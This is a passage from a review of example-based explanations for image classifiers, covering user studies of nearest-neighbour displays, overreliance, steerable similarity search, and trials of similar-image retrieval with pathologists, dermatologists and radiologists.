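All 12 pathologists preferred SMILY, and they found more useful images with less effort when using it. Cai and colleagues found no significant difference in diagnostic accuracy or in the pathologists' confidence, but with only 36 diagnoses per program, the study could have failed to detect a difference in accuracy of 20 percentage points.

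The pathologists also used the tools in a way the designers had not planned. When a search returned surprising images, they couldn't tell whether the program had gone wrong or they had missed something. One kept seeing examples of an abnormality that can precede cancer and began to doubt their own reading. To find out, pathologists cropped out whatever they suspected of misleading the program and searched again. If the surprising images disappear, the cropped part probably caused them. Papernot and McDaniel used the same reasoning when they cropped the ball out of a photograph. But SMILY makes no prediction, so the test can explain only its search results.

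### A context image that changes the weights

A program can also change how it measures similarity instead of moving the query. Born and colleagues published a model in April 2026 that does this with a context image. In one of their examples, the task is to pick the odd one out among pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. Without context, their model picks the dog, because the other two pictures show vehicles. Given a picture of a deer as context, people pick the canoe, because the other two show animals.

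The model calculates the similarity of images i and j in context c as

s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀA_c xⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the embeddings of the two images after a fixed transform that also scales them to length 1. A single network layer calculates A_c, a square table of weights, from the embedding of the context image. If A_c has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the formula gives ordinary cosine similarity.

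Suppose an embedding has one number for animals and one for vehicles. The dog is (1, 0), the canoe is (0, 1) and the horse-cart is (0.6, 0.8). Using a deer as context might double the weight of the first number and halve the weight of the second.

| Pair | Item left out | Similarity with equal weights | Similarity with the deer as context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse-cart and canoe | Dog | **0.8** | 0.4 |
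| Horse-cart and dog | Canoe | 0.6 | **1.2** |
| Dog and canoe | Horse-cart | 0 | 0 |

The training data came from about a million trials of an earlier experiment, in which people saw a central image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues turned each answer into six triplets, each containing the two chosen images and one of the rejected ones. They treated the rejected image as the odd one out and the central image as the context. Penalties kept the fixed transform and the table of weights from departing further than necessary from the original space.

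They tested several networks, including a version of DINOv2 that AligNet training had already aligned with human judgments. Its accuracy at picking the same odd one out as people was 0.577 without further changes, 0.598 with the fixed transform alone and 0.687 with context.

Part of this improvement may come from how Born and colleagues built the test. People had compared everything with the central image, which the models without context never saw. A simple rule that leaves out whichever image is furthest from the central image might also do well, but they do not report trying one. They also removed every triplet in which two images belonged to the same category, so the result doesn't show whether context helps to choose among hundreds of pneumonia X-rays.

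The weights are also hard to explain to a user. Born and colleagues note that their model can reweight any direction in the learned space, whereas people shift their attention among a limited set of features. A radiologist could supply a second X-ray as context, but the program couldn't show which features it had given more weight.

### Naming the aspect in words

*The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (July 2026) lets the user name the aspect directly, for example "colour" or "pose". Its measure is TPIPS (Text-Prompted Image Perceptual Similarity). To train and test it, the researchers collected 1,044,495 human judgments on 24,342 triplets of computer-generated pictures.

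They designed each triplet so that the odd one out would depend on the aspect. In one of their examples, a language model describes three pictures of a golden retriever in a park. The dog is lying down in the first and sitting in the other two, the second has duller light, and the third has autumn trees. An image generator then draws pictures from such descriptions. Five people picked the odd one out for each aspect or answered "can't tell", and also judged which picture was most different overall.

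TPIPS starts from Qwen3-VL-Embedding, an existing model that embeds pictures and text. In the version meant for searching, the model receives each picture with an instruction that names the aspect, so the same picture gets one embedding for colour and another for pose. The program calculates the cosine similarity of each pair among the three pictures, divides it by 0.05 and converts the three results into probabilities as AligNet's teacher does. For example, similarities of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70 become probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% for leaving out the picture outside each pair. Training brings these probabilities closer to the shares of people's votes.

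The researchers compared TPIPS with other measures, including two leading vision-language models of the time, which rated each pair's similarity from 0 to 10.

| Measure | Agreement with a person's choice |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.3% |
| DreamSim, which ignores the aspect | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding before this training | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.4% |
| TPIPS, embedding each picture separately | 64.1% |
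| TPIPS, processing both pictures together | 64.7% |
| Another person | 67.5% |

The general models were at a disadvantage because they rated pictures in pairs, while people had seen all three at once. When Gemini 3.1 Pro saw all three, its agreement with people rose to 62.0%, still below that of TPIPS. TPIPS also did better than these models on pictures from 17 image-editing and graphics programs that were not used in its training.

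Even when the user names one aspect, others can still affect the results. When the researchers used TPIPS to compare a picture of two ducks with other pictures by number of objects, it rated other pairs of ducks as more similar than pairs of other objects. A radiologist who asked for similar haze might likewise get patients of similar build. None of the tests used medical images, and teaching the model a term like "fused glands" would probably require judgments from pathologists. A hospital would also have to store a separate embedding of every case for each aspect that doctors might name.

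### Searching for a diagnosis one already favours

A pathologist who suspects grade 4 has good reason to ask for images with more fused glands, a sign of that grade. But the slider will then tend to return more grade 4 images whatever the patient's tissue looks like, as in the example with images A and B, so counting them as support for grade 4 would be circular. Some of the pathologists used the slider more soundly, by viewing images across its whole range and judging where the patient's tissue belonged.

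Some pathologists in the study by Cai and colleagues treated the results as evidence. They felt reassured when more and more similar images appeared under the diagnosis they had in mind, although one said that refining a search could also show that they were on the wrong path. Another worried about "injecting too much of my interpretation into it". Cai and colleagues saw no sign of worse decisions but warn of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and accept evidence that fits existing beliefs.

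A 2003 experiment by Berner and colleagues, described in Solomon's *Decision Biases in User Agreement with Intelligent Decision Aids* (2015), gives the most direct evidence that steering a search can lead users to confirm what they already think. Clinicians wrote their own queries for a program that gave recommendations. Those with enough expertise to write good queries mostly confirmed what they already knew. The others also tended to confirm their first ideas, which were often wrong.

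Adjusting a program can also make people trust it more. In an experiment by Solomon, 168 people predicted the scores of 12 baseball games with the help of a program. Forty-nine of them chose which statistics the program should emphasise, and the other 119 used settings copied from someone in the first group with similar opinions about the statistics. Unknown to them, the settings had no effect, and everyone got the same eight good recommendations and four poor ones. Those who had chosen the settings were more likely to follow both kinds, and a belief that they had improved the program did not explain the difference. Solomon found the same tendency in a later experiment on exercise advice, where the settings did affect the recommendations. Pathologists' extra trust in SMILY may therefore have come partly from being able to adjust it, and not only from better results.

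Even experts can rely more on a computer's estimate when it is wrong in the same way as their own. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and, after a two-week break, with a computer's estimate. They calculated how much weight the experts' final answers gave to each estimate. When the computer's estimate was close to the expert's own and wrong in the same direction, the weights were 0.60 for the computer's estimate and 0.25 for the expert's. When the two estimates were more than 15 percentage points apart, the weights were 0.43 for the computer's and 0.47 for the expert's.

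That comparison is less clear than it looks because Rosbach and colleagues included a close pair only if the final answer was also wrong in the same direction, which may have affected the weights. The experts also could not steer the computer. The pattern still agrees with an earlier experiment summarised in *What's the Difference?* (2026), in which mental-health professionals and students accepted a mock AI recommendation more readily when it matched their own preliminary diagnosis.

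Giving users more control over explanations has also had mixed results. In experiments reported in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021), people found an AI system's help more useful when they could interact with its explanations, but their decisions improved little. The researchers suggest the interaction may have reinforced people's biases.

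Cai and colleagues propose that a program could point out refinements the user has not tried, or adjustments that bring up more cases of a diagnosis the user is not considering. SMILY already lets users group the results by diagnosis. If it always showed the nearest image of each grade, as neutral support does, image A would stay on the screen after the slider moved, and the pathologist could still compare it with the patient's tissue.

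### What steered cases can explain

Steering also weakens the connection between the displayed cases and a model's prediction. Suppose a hospital added SMILY's sliders to a classifier that had graded the tissue at (3, 2) as grade 3. Setting the slider to 0.5 would move the search to (4, 2.5) and display image B, a grade 4 cancer, but the prediction would still be grade 3 because the classifier never used the new point. A context image or a named aspect would not move the point, but it would rank the cases by a similarity that the classifier did not use, so those cases would not explain the prediction either.

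This follows from how the searches work. None of the three projects measured how much it would mislead users, because none of their systems explains a classifier's prediction. A designer could reduce the problem by keeping the original neighbours on the screen and labelling the steered ones as requested by the user.

The program could also run each change through the classifier. The classifier can grade a crop like any other image, and a shifted embedding can go straight into its final layer if the search uses the classifier's own learned space. If moving the query towards fused glands changed the prediction from grade 3 to grade 4, the pathologist would learn that the classifier is sensitive to that direction. The result would need careful interpretation, because the shifted point may not correspond to any real tissue, and the direction may include other features that tend to occur with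 fused glands.

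## Choosing which cases to show and testing them on lay users

Most viewers never adjust the search, so the cases they see depend on the designer's selection rule. A program can show the nearest cases with the predicted label, the nearest case from each of several likely classes, or a more distant case that supports the prediction more strongly. To compare such rules, researchers often show people an image, the model's label for it and some cases, and ask whether the label is right.

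A good display helps people accept a model's correct predictions and reject its wrong ones. If it makes them accept more of both, it has increased their trust without helping them tell which predictions are correct. Researchers call accepting a model's wrong predictions "overreliance".

### Neighbours from the predicted class

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared nearest neighbours with heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered to the prediction. Of the 320 people recruited online, about half judged labels for ImageNet photographs, and the rest judged labels for photographs of 120 dog breeds.

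Everyone saw the classifier's label, its confidence, a short definition of the label and three random photographs from the predicted class. Some people also saw a heatmap. Others saw the three photographs from that class nearest to the new image in the classifier's learned space. The table covers ordinary photographs, half of them with wrong labels.

| Additional display | ImageNet: right labels accepted | ImageNet: wrong labels rejected | Dogs: right labels accepted | Dogs: wrong labels rejected |
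|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 60.8% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 89.1% | 59.4% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 86.7% | 60.3% | 79.0% | 32.5% |
| Heatmap of the main object, made without the classifier | 83.8% | 60.4% | 71.2% | 46.2% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 89.3% | 63.3% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

On ImageNet, neighbours helped people accept right labels and reject wrong ones. In one example, the classifier had labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, and the nearest lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. On dogs, neighbours made people accept more labels, both right and wrong. The nearest dogs of the wrong breed often looked so much like the dog in the picture that people who didn't know the breeds could hardly tell them apart.

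Whether neighbours improved accuracy on dogs therefore depends on how often the classifier is wrong. When half the labels were wrong, people with neighbours were right 56.7% of the time and people with no additional display 58.3%. Nguyen and colleagues also weighted the results to match the full collection of dog photographs, where most labels are right. People with neighbours then scored 82.9%, higher than every other group and slightly higher than the 81.1% scored by a simple rule that accepts any label with a confidence of at least 50%.

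The participants also saw adversarial images, to which the researchers had added faint noise designed to make the classifier fail. On ImageNet, people shown neighbours rejected 75.1% of the resulting wrong labels, more than any other group. On dog images, people did best with no additional display. The reported averages imply that people without one rejected about 68% of the wrong labels, compared with about 58% for people shown neighbours.

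Eleven machine-learning researchers also took the ImageNet test. The six who saw neighbours were right 76.7% of the time, and the five who saw GradCAM heatmaps were right 68.0% of the time. These groups are too small to estimate the difference reliably.

### How a look-alike makes a wrong label look right

Searching for a past case to justify a prediction turns one up even when the predicted label is wrong, and the larger the case base, the more similar that case is likely to be to the input. This is a particular problem with bird species or dog breeds, where members of different classes can look more alike than members of the same class.

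*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) reports that people relied too much on neighbours in a test with bird photographs. One group saw up to five neighbours from the predicted species and rejected only 33.2% of the wrong labels. Another group, which saw only a label and a confidence score, rejected 41.2%. The groups judged different classifiers, so differences in the classifiers' mistakes may explain some of the gap. In the HIVE study, people likewise accepted more than half of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions.

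In the 2022 test, the classifier predicted by a vote among the 20 nearest photographs and the program displayed some of those, so the explanation was faithful to the model. An explanation can therefore show what the model used and still make people worse at noticing its mistakes.

### One neighbour from each likely class

If neighbours from one class mislead people because they offer no comparison, the program can also show neighbours from other classes. In *PCNN* (short for "probable-class nearest neighbours"), Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) displayed the nearest photograph from each of the five species that a bird classifier rated most probable. This resembles neutral support, except that the viewer also sees the prediction and is shown only the most likely of the 200 species.

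In one example, the model labels a bird as a Caspian tern. Five photographs of Caspian terns all look convincing to someone who doesn't know that other terns look much the same. Photographs of five different species make the resemblance clear.

They tested both displays on 60 people from their own institution, who each judged 30 labels.

| | Five photographs of the predicted species | One photograph from each of five species |
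|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 | 27 |
| Right labels accepted | 91.0% | 79.8% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 22.3% | 49.3% |
| All answers correct | 54.6% | 64.6% |

People rejected more than twice as many wrong labels when they saw several species, but they also rejected more right ones. The net gain of 10 percentage points depends on the share of wrong labels in the test, which was about half. On the full set of test photographs, the model was wrong only 11.4% of the time. If people accepted and rejected those labels at the same rates, they would be right about 83% of the time with one species and 76% with several. Someone who accepted every label would be right 88.6% of the time.

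At these rates, showing several species improves overall accuracy only if more than about 29% of the labels are wrong. People might reject fewer labels if they rarely saw a wrong one, so the true threshold could be different. Some mistakes also do more harm than others, so a hospital might have doctors recheck some correct diagnoses if this helped them catch more wrong ones.

The neighbours also improved the model's predictions. Nguyen and colleagues trained a second network, the comparator, to estimate how likely two photographs are to show the same species. For each of the classifier's ten most likely species, they multiplied the classifier's probability by the comparator's score for the nearest photograph of that species. Suppose the classifier gives Caspian tern 0.5 and elegant tern 0.4, and the comparator's scores are 0.3 and 0.9. The products are 0.15 and 0.36, so the prediction changes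 to elegant tern. This method raised accuracy from 85.8% to 88.6%. The neighbours help determine the final label, but they don't explain why the classifier gave those ten species the highest probabilities.

When the researchers chose among the likely species by cosine similarity to the nearest photographs in the classifier's learned space, accuracy was 60.2%, compared with 87.7% when they used the comparator's scores alone. Among look-alike species, the closest photograph in that space was therefore often of the wrong species.

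### Marking the parts that match

A program can also show which parts of two pictures it matched. The classifiers that Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen built for their 2022 study do this in four steps:

1. Find the 50 training photographs whose embeddings are closest to the new photograph's.
2. Divide the photographs into 49 patches each, and choose five pairs of matching patches between the new photograph and each of the 50.
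3. Rank the 50 photographs again by how well these patches match, and predict the most common label among the top 20.
4. Show up to five photographs with the predicted label, with boxes around the matching patches.

One version, EMD-Corr, compares every patch in one picture with every patch in the other before it chooses the pairs. The other version, CHM-Corr, first uses a separate network to find each patch's counterpart and then measures how similar the two are. In one example, a plain vote among neighbours labelled an ibex as a parachute because the ibex and parachute pictures both showed clouds in a blue sky. CHM-Corr matched mostly parts of the animal and labelled it correctly.

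The researchers tested the displays on 709 people, with about 60 in each group. Half the labels were wrong. They showed some groups the same photographs without the boxes to find out whether the boxes themselves helped.

| Classifier and display | Correct answers, ImageNet | Correct answers, birds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, no explanation | 81.6% | 65.5% |
| Vote among neighbours, photographs only | 75.8% | 64.8% |
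| EMD-Corr, photographs only | 77.7% | 64.1% |
| EMD-Corr, photographs with boxes | 78.9% | 67.6% |
| CHM-Corr, photographs only | 77.6% | 65.7% |
| CHM-Corr, photographs with boxes | 77.2% | 69.7% |

On birds, adding boxes to the same photographs raised accuracy by 3.5 points for EMD-Corr and 4.0 for CHM-Corr. People who saw CHM-Corr's boxes rejected more of the wrong labels than people without an explanation (53.5% versus 41.2%), but accepted fewer of the right ones (86.0% versus 89.9%).

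The researchers suggest that people became more sceptical when a box surrounded an uninformative piece of background. If so, the boxes helped partly by showing people matches they didn't find meaningful. The patches that worked best for the model also differed from those a birdwatcher would choose. When the researchers made CHM-Corr compare five standard body parts, such as the beak and the tail, its own accuracy fell from 83.3% to about 81.5%.

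On ImageNet, the boxes made no significant difference, and people did best without any explanation. They already knew most of the objects, so they may have had little to learn from the neighbours. Each classifier's users also judged a different set of predictions, so the ordinary classifier's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

The researchers also calculated the accuracy of accepting the classifier's most confident labels automatically and leaving the rest to people. On both collections, the most accurate combination was the ordinary classifier and people who saw no explanation, with 88.6% on ImageNet and 87.5% on birds. Better explanations of a slightly less accurate classifier did not make up for its lower accuracy.

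### Showing the model's mistakes on similar cases

Neighbours can also help people spot a model's weaknesses if the display includes the model's prediction for each neighbour. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) showed people the two nearest training cases, whatever their labels, along with each case's true label and the label the model gave it. If the model had misjudged a very similar case, the viewer could see this and trust the new prediction less.

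Twenty-six people took part, most of them experienced in machine learning. Half judged from census details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed a person's profession from a short biography. They first decided 16 cases without the model's predictions. They then saw the same cases with the predictions, half with the two neighbours and half with feature weights, which show how much each detail or word contributed to the prediction.

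When shown feature weights, people did no better than they had alone and relied too much on the model's wrong predictions. When shown neighbouring cases, they relied less on wrong predictions and did better than either they or the model had alone. They couldn't have done this by copying the nearest case's label, which was right only 63% of the time for incomes and 60% for professions.

However, the model was easier to outperform than usual, because Chen and colleagues had picked cases so that it was right on 62.5% of them. Its normal accuracy was 80.8% for incomes and 75.4% for professions. The researchers describe their numerical analysis as exploratory, since the study had only 26 participants.

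The participants' think-aloud comments help to explain the difference. They overruled the model when they had a strong sense of the right answer, disagreed with the evidence in the explanation, or saw signs that the model was unreliable. One ignored a prediction about a truck driver because they knew that some truck drivers earn a lot. Feature weights seemed to interfere with this judgment, especially when they appeared as highlights on the text. One participant complained that the highlights made them "think less". Neighbours appeared separately from the new case, so people could read the case and form an opinion first.

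Other experiments have had conflicting results on whether examples are better than feature weights. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Wang and Yin in which examples were worse at helping people decide when to rely on a model. They note that the studies used different kinds of examples, tasks and data. The way examples were selected may also explain some of the conflict, since two neighbours that show the model's mistakes give a viewer more reason for doubt than several neighbours from the predicted class.

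### Borderline cases

Researchers in case-based reasoning had begun testing explanations on users long before these image experiments. The survey by Poché and colleagues lists a 2003 study by Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey that evaluated how useful case-based explanations are. Doyle and colleagues then asked whether the nearest case is the most convincing one. Their 2004 answer, as described in *Even if Explanations* (2023), applies the a fortiori reasoning that lawyers use with precedents.

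Suppose a program recommends sending home a child with a chest infection who takes 45 breaths a minute. Among earlier patients who went home safely, the most similar took 44 breaths a minute and another took 55. The second case is less similar but supports the recommendation more strongly, because that patient was more ill than the new one. Such a case is called semi-factual, since it suggests that the outcome would be the same even if the child were more ill.

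The program finds a set of nearest neighbours, then reranks them by utility, a score for how much each difference strengthens the argument. If each breath above 45 adds one point, a patient who took 55 scores 10 and one who took 44 scores 0. The designers must define these scores separately for each outcome, and perhaps for each kind of user. Doyle and colleagues argued that utility often falls again near the boundary between two outcomes. A very ill child who went home safely may have been an exception, so the case convinces people less.

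In their medical user test, these cases gave better explanations than the three nearest neighbours. In a later test, published in 2006, the researchers had to redefine the utility scores halfway through to match users' assessments better. This makes the result harder to generalise, because they partly fitted the scores to the people judging the explanations.

A convincing case can also encourage overreliance, because the program searches for the strongest available argument for its recommendation even when the recommendation is wrong. To measure this risk, researchers would have to show people wrong recommendations and count how often they accept them. The utility scores describe what users find convincing, which may differ from what the model used.

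### Adjusting a case for its differences

Estate agents value a house by starting from the sale price of a similar one and adjusting it for each difference. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to explain a model's estimates. The adjustments are the adaptation step of case-based reasoning, which a display of similar X-rays leaves out.

The simplest adjustment uses a fixed rate for each attribute, such as $150 per square foot. But an extra 100 square feet may add less to the price of a large house than to that of a small one. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculate a "trace", a series of imaginary houses that starts at the sold house and ends at the new one. Ideally, only one attribute changes at each step, and the price changes as the model predicts.

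Suppose a house with 1,500 square feet, 3 miles from the city centre and in condition 3, sold for $500,000. The new house has 2,000 square feet, is 5 miles from the centre and is in condition 4.

| Change | Adjustment at fixed rates | Adjustment along the trace | Price along the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale price | | | $500,000 |
| Living area, 1,500 to 2,000 square feet | +$75,000 | +$60,000 | $560,000 |
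| Condition, 3 to 4 | +$10,000 | +$10,000 | $570,000 |
| Distance, 3 to 5 miles | −$20,000 | −$30,000 | **$540,000** |

Fixed rates would give $565,000. If the trace for a second sold house gives $560,000, the program averages the two prices, giving more weight to the more similar house. With weights of 60% and 40%, the estimate is 0.6 × $540,000 + 0.4 × $560,000 = $548,000.

The program finds the trace by fitting a chain of straight segments to the model's predictions. It penalizes chains that change many attributes in one step, change the same attribute twice, reverse direction or take very uneven steps. These penalties are meant to make the trace easier to follow, but they also make it less faithful to the model.

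In the paper's sample screen, the program adjusts a house's $600,000 sale price down by about $29,000, although the model's predictions for the two houses differ by almost $50,000. The trace therefore misses about two-fifths of the difference it should explain. One step adds $44,800 for being 0.05 miles closer to the centre. A viewer who finds that implausible can at least see where it enters the estimate.

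Zhang and colleagues tested four displays on 330 people online, who estimated either house prices or salaries. The displays showed similar cases alone, with a linear formula fitted to them, with fixed-rate adjustments, or with traces. For each estimate, participants gave a range they were 90% sure contained the true value.

People shown traces made significantly smaller errors and gave narrower ranges than people shown the other displays, who did not differ significantly from one another. Errors fell when people saw two cases instead of one, but rose when they saw four instead of three. People did not rate the traces as significantly more helpful or easier to use.

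The smaller errors may not mean that people understood the model better. Every display also included a combined estimate, and in the researchers' simulations the estimates from traces were the most accurate. Participants could have reduced their errors just by staying close to the combined estimate. In a preliminary study with 25 students, one participant who saw fixed-rate adjustments checked that each adjustment went in a sensible direction and then followed the program's price. Another, who had traces, stopped opening them after a few cases.

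Five real-estate professionals generally liked the traces because adjusting one attribute at a time resembles their own work. One warned that the imaginary houses have no market prices, so each further adjustment could add uncertainty.

Like the comparison of legal cases by factors, this method needs attributes that people can name, so it suits houses better than X-ray embeddings.

### Language models in place of participants

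Testing every selection rule on people is slow and expensive, but automatic scores can be a poor substitute. In the 2021 study of heatmaps, Nguyen and colleagues compared three standard scores for heatmap quality with how accurately people judged labels. The correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.22, so the scores were poor predictors of whether a heatmap would help people.

In *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (November 2026), Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley tested whether multimodal models could replace human participants. They adapted five published user studies, gave the tasks to 14 models and checked whether the explanations ranked in the same order with the models as with humans. They did not expect the scores themselves to match.

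One of the five was Chen and colleagues' study of incomes and professions. Kenny and colleagues took these orders from that study's average accuracies. "Saliency" here means feature weights, and participants in the control condition had no AI help.

| Task | Highest human accuracy | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Nearest neighbours | Control | Saliency |
| Profession | Nearest neighbours | Saliency | Control |

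Some of the differences behind these rankings were not statistically significant. The control condition included neither the model's prediction nor an explanation, so comparisons with it measure the combined effect of both.

On incomes, all 14 models ranked the three conditions in an order that correlated positively with the human one, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.67. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because three conditions have only six possible orders, and half of them correlate positively with any given order. An order that differs from the human one only by swapping the top two or the bottom two still has a correlation of 0.5. Four models matched the human order exactly, while random ordering would produce two or three matches on average. For eight models, the 95% interval for the correlation was entirely above zero.

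Models are a poor substitute for people on tasks that are easy for the models but hard for people. On the professions task, the models did so well without help that explanations had little room to improve their accuracy, so Kenny and colleagues left it out of their main results.

They also work out when a model should rank explanations correctly even though its scores are wrong. Suppose people are 70% accurate with one explanation and 65% with another. If a model scores 80% and 77%, its scores are 10 and 12 points too high, but the ranking is right because those errors differ by less than the 5-point gap between the human scores. If it scores 80% and 83%, its errors differ by 8 points and the ranking reverses.

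As expected, models were more likely to order two conditions correctly when the human difference between them was large. Across 26 comparisons, the size of the human difference had a correlation of 0.54 with the share of models that got the order right. Models are therefore least dependable for choosing between two displays that work almost equally well.

The models' rankings matched the human rankings most closely for a 2000 study of film recommendations, with an average correlation of 0.76. Participants in that study were most willing to see a film when the explanation showed how viewers with similar tastes had rated it. The study measured how persuasive the explanations were, so a model that reproduces its results may still fail to predict which explanations help people notice mistakes.

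None of the five studies asked the models to judge whether two photographs looked alike. The odd-one-out results from Athreya and Malladi suggest that the models would do this poorly, since even GPT-5.5, one of the 14 models and the best in that test, often gave different answers from people. A model might therefore miss the resemblance that leads people to accept a wrong dog breed, or detect one that people don't see.

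Kenny and colleagues recommend using models alongside tests on people, for example to pick the most promising explanations for a human trial. They suggest about 100 runs per model as a starting point. In their data, samples of that size reproduced 93.4% of the pairwise orders found in a model's full results. More runs make a model's ranking more stable, but they can't correct a ranking that differs from people's.

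## Trials of similar-image search with doctors

Doctors know which differences between two images matter, so similar cases might help them more than they help lay viewers. Most trials with doctors test search programs that show earlier cases without making a prediction. The trials measure whether the cases improve diagnoses, not whether they explain a model's answer.

The largest trial found no benefit from similar images. In *Human–Computer Collaboration for Skin Cancer Recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) recruited 302 people from 41 countries, including 169 dermatologists, 77 dermatologists in training and 38 general practitioners. Participants diagnosed magnified photographs of pigmented skin lesions in batches of 28, with four of each of seven conditions. They diagnosed each batch first without help and then with one of four kinds of help.

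Three of the four kinds of help came from the same neural network. It could give a probability for each of the seven conditions, give a single probability that the lesion was malignant, or retrieve the stored images with the most similar embeddings. The fourth showed how often earlier human raters had chosen each condition.

With the seven probabilities from the network, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. Neither the similar images nor the single probability improved accuracy. Participants took an average of 16.5 seconds per answer with similar images, compared with 4.6 seconds with the seven probabilities and 5.6 seconds without help. They enlarged few of the small pictures, and fewer the longer they used the program.

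Tschandl and colleagues conclude that the kind of help a doctor gets should suit the task. Someone choosing among seven conditions can read the likely answer off seven probabilities, but working it out from similar images takes time and effort because they have to judge resemblances. They add that they tested only one kind of image search and that another might still help, pointing to SMILY, whose refinement tools pathologists had liked.

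The program showed the four closest images of each condition, 28 in all, in effect a large version of neutral support. Because every condition appeared equally often, participants could not find the likely diagnosis by counting labels. The seven probabilities, however, showed them the network's answer. Their 77.0% is almost the same as the network's average of 77.7% across the seven conditions, so they could have done about as well by accepting its top answer every time.

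The images were also retrieved using an ordinary classifier's learned space. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the nearest image of each class in such a space helped lay people no more than random images did. The doctors may have ignored the images partly because they, too, couldn't see the resemblances.

### Comparing images or counting labels

Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues (2023) got a very different result in a smaller dermatology study, *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*. They tested a search program on one experienced dermatologist and eight residents (doctors in specialist training). Each doctor first diagnosed 100 images without the program. After a one-day break, they saw the same images upside down, next to the six stored images the program rated most similar, each with a coloured border showing its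 diagnosis.

Average accuracy rose from 62.2% to 84.9%, and average confidence from 3.11 to 3.86 out of 5. But the six images could come from any of the seven conditions, so a reader could count the borders and choose the most common label among the six. The last column below shows how often that label was right.

| Reader | Alone | With similar images | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist | 85% | 92% | 89% |
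| Resident 1 | 44% | 84% | 90% |
| Resident 2 | 60% | 74% | 89% |
| Resident 3 | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| Resident 4 | 62% | 88% | 89% |
| Resident 5 | 66% | 83% | 86% |
| Resident 6 | 65% | 79% | 92% |
| Resident 7 | 60% | 89% | 93% |
| Resident 8 | 38% | 79% | 88% |

Seven of the nine readers would have done better by naming the most common label without looking at any pictures. This rule was right about 89% of the time on average, so the whole improvement could have come from the labels.

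That doesn't prove that the readers copied the most common label. Most of them scored lower than they would have by always choosing it, so they must have departed from it fairly often. Resident 3 must have been right about at least four of the eight images for which that label was wrong, and the dermatologist about at least three of 11. Comparing the pictures may have helped them with those images, or they may already have known the answer.

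With the similar images, readers corrected 224 wrong diagnoses and changed 20 right ones to wrong ones. Gassner and colleagues take the small number of new errors as a sign that the program does not cause overconfident mistakes. However, 12 of the 20 new errors matched the most common label, and that label was wrong in only about 92 of the 900 readings, so readers had few chances to be misled by it. Accuracy on those 92 or so readings, before and after readers saw the similar images, would be the best evidence of whether they compared the images, but the published averages combine these readings with the rest.

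The mix of lesions could also explain part of the improvement. Almost 80% of the images showed ordinary moles, so calling every lesion a mole would have scored higher than seven of the nine readers did without help. At first, readers mistook 171 other lesions for melanoma and missed 21 of 64 melanomas. With the similar images, these errors fell to 81 and 14. Seeing so many images labelled "mole" may have taught readers to suspect melanoma less often, whatever the lesion looked like. Tschandl and colleagues ruled this out by using equal numbers of each condition.

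### Five studies of chest CT

Radiologists have tested similar-image search most often on interstitial lung diseases, a large group of disorders that inflame or scar the lungs. Many are rare, and they often look alike on CT scans.

Three of the studies used versions of the same Siemens program, Similar Patient Search. The user outlines an abnormal area, and the program lists the diseases whose stored images are closest to it in a learned space, with reference text on each. *Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System* (Pogarell, Bayerl and colleagues, 2021) tested the program with medical students and radiology residents. *AI co-pilot* (Haubold, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) used it for rare diseases, and *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT* (Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues, 2025) used it for the most common ones.

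The other two studies used different programs. *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system* (Röhrich, Heidinger and colleagues, 2022) tested a prototype from the company contextflow. *Content-based Image Retrieval by Using Deep Learning for Interstitial Lung Disease Diagnosis* (Choe, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) used a program that retrieved the three scans whose disease patterns were most similar in extent and distribution, and showed them with their diagnoses.

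| Study | Readers | Scans | Readings with the program | Accuracy without and with it | Time per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pogarell and colleagues, 2021 | 3 students | 50 | Same scans, two months later | 18%, 28%, 44% → 84%, 82%, 90% | Not measured |
| Same study | 3 residents | 50 | Same scans, two months later | 56%, 56%, 70% → 94%, 90%, 96% | Not measured |
| Choe and colleagues, 2022 | 8, varied experience | 80 | Same scans, two weeks later | 46.1% → 60.9% | – |
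| Röhrich and colleagues, 2022 | 4 residents, 4 senior radiologists | 108 | Different scans, 9 to 15 months later | 44.9% → 46.7% | 279 → 222 s |
| Haubold and colleagues, 2023 | 5 residents | 50 | Same scans, at least three months later | 18.4% → 33.6% | 205 → 251 s |
| Böttcher and colleagues, 2025 | 2 residents | 14 | Same scans, six weeks later | 35.7% → 46.4% | 166 → 145 s |

Two of these rows differ from the headline results. Röhrich and colleagues report that overall accuracy rose from 34.7% to 42.2% (p = 0.083), but their results table shows that these figures cover only the scans for which a radiologist looked something up. Across all scans, accuracy rose by 1.8 percentage points. Radiologists also looked things up more often with the program, for 154 scans instead of 95, so the 42.2% probably includes easier scans that they would otherwise have diagnosed from memory.

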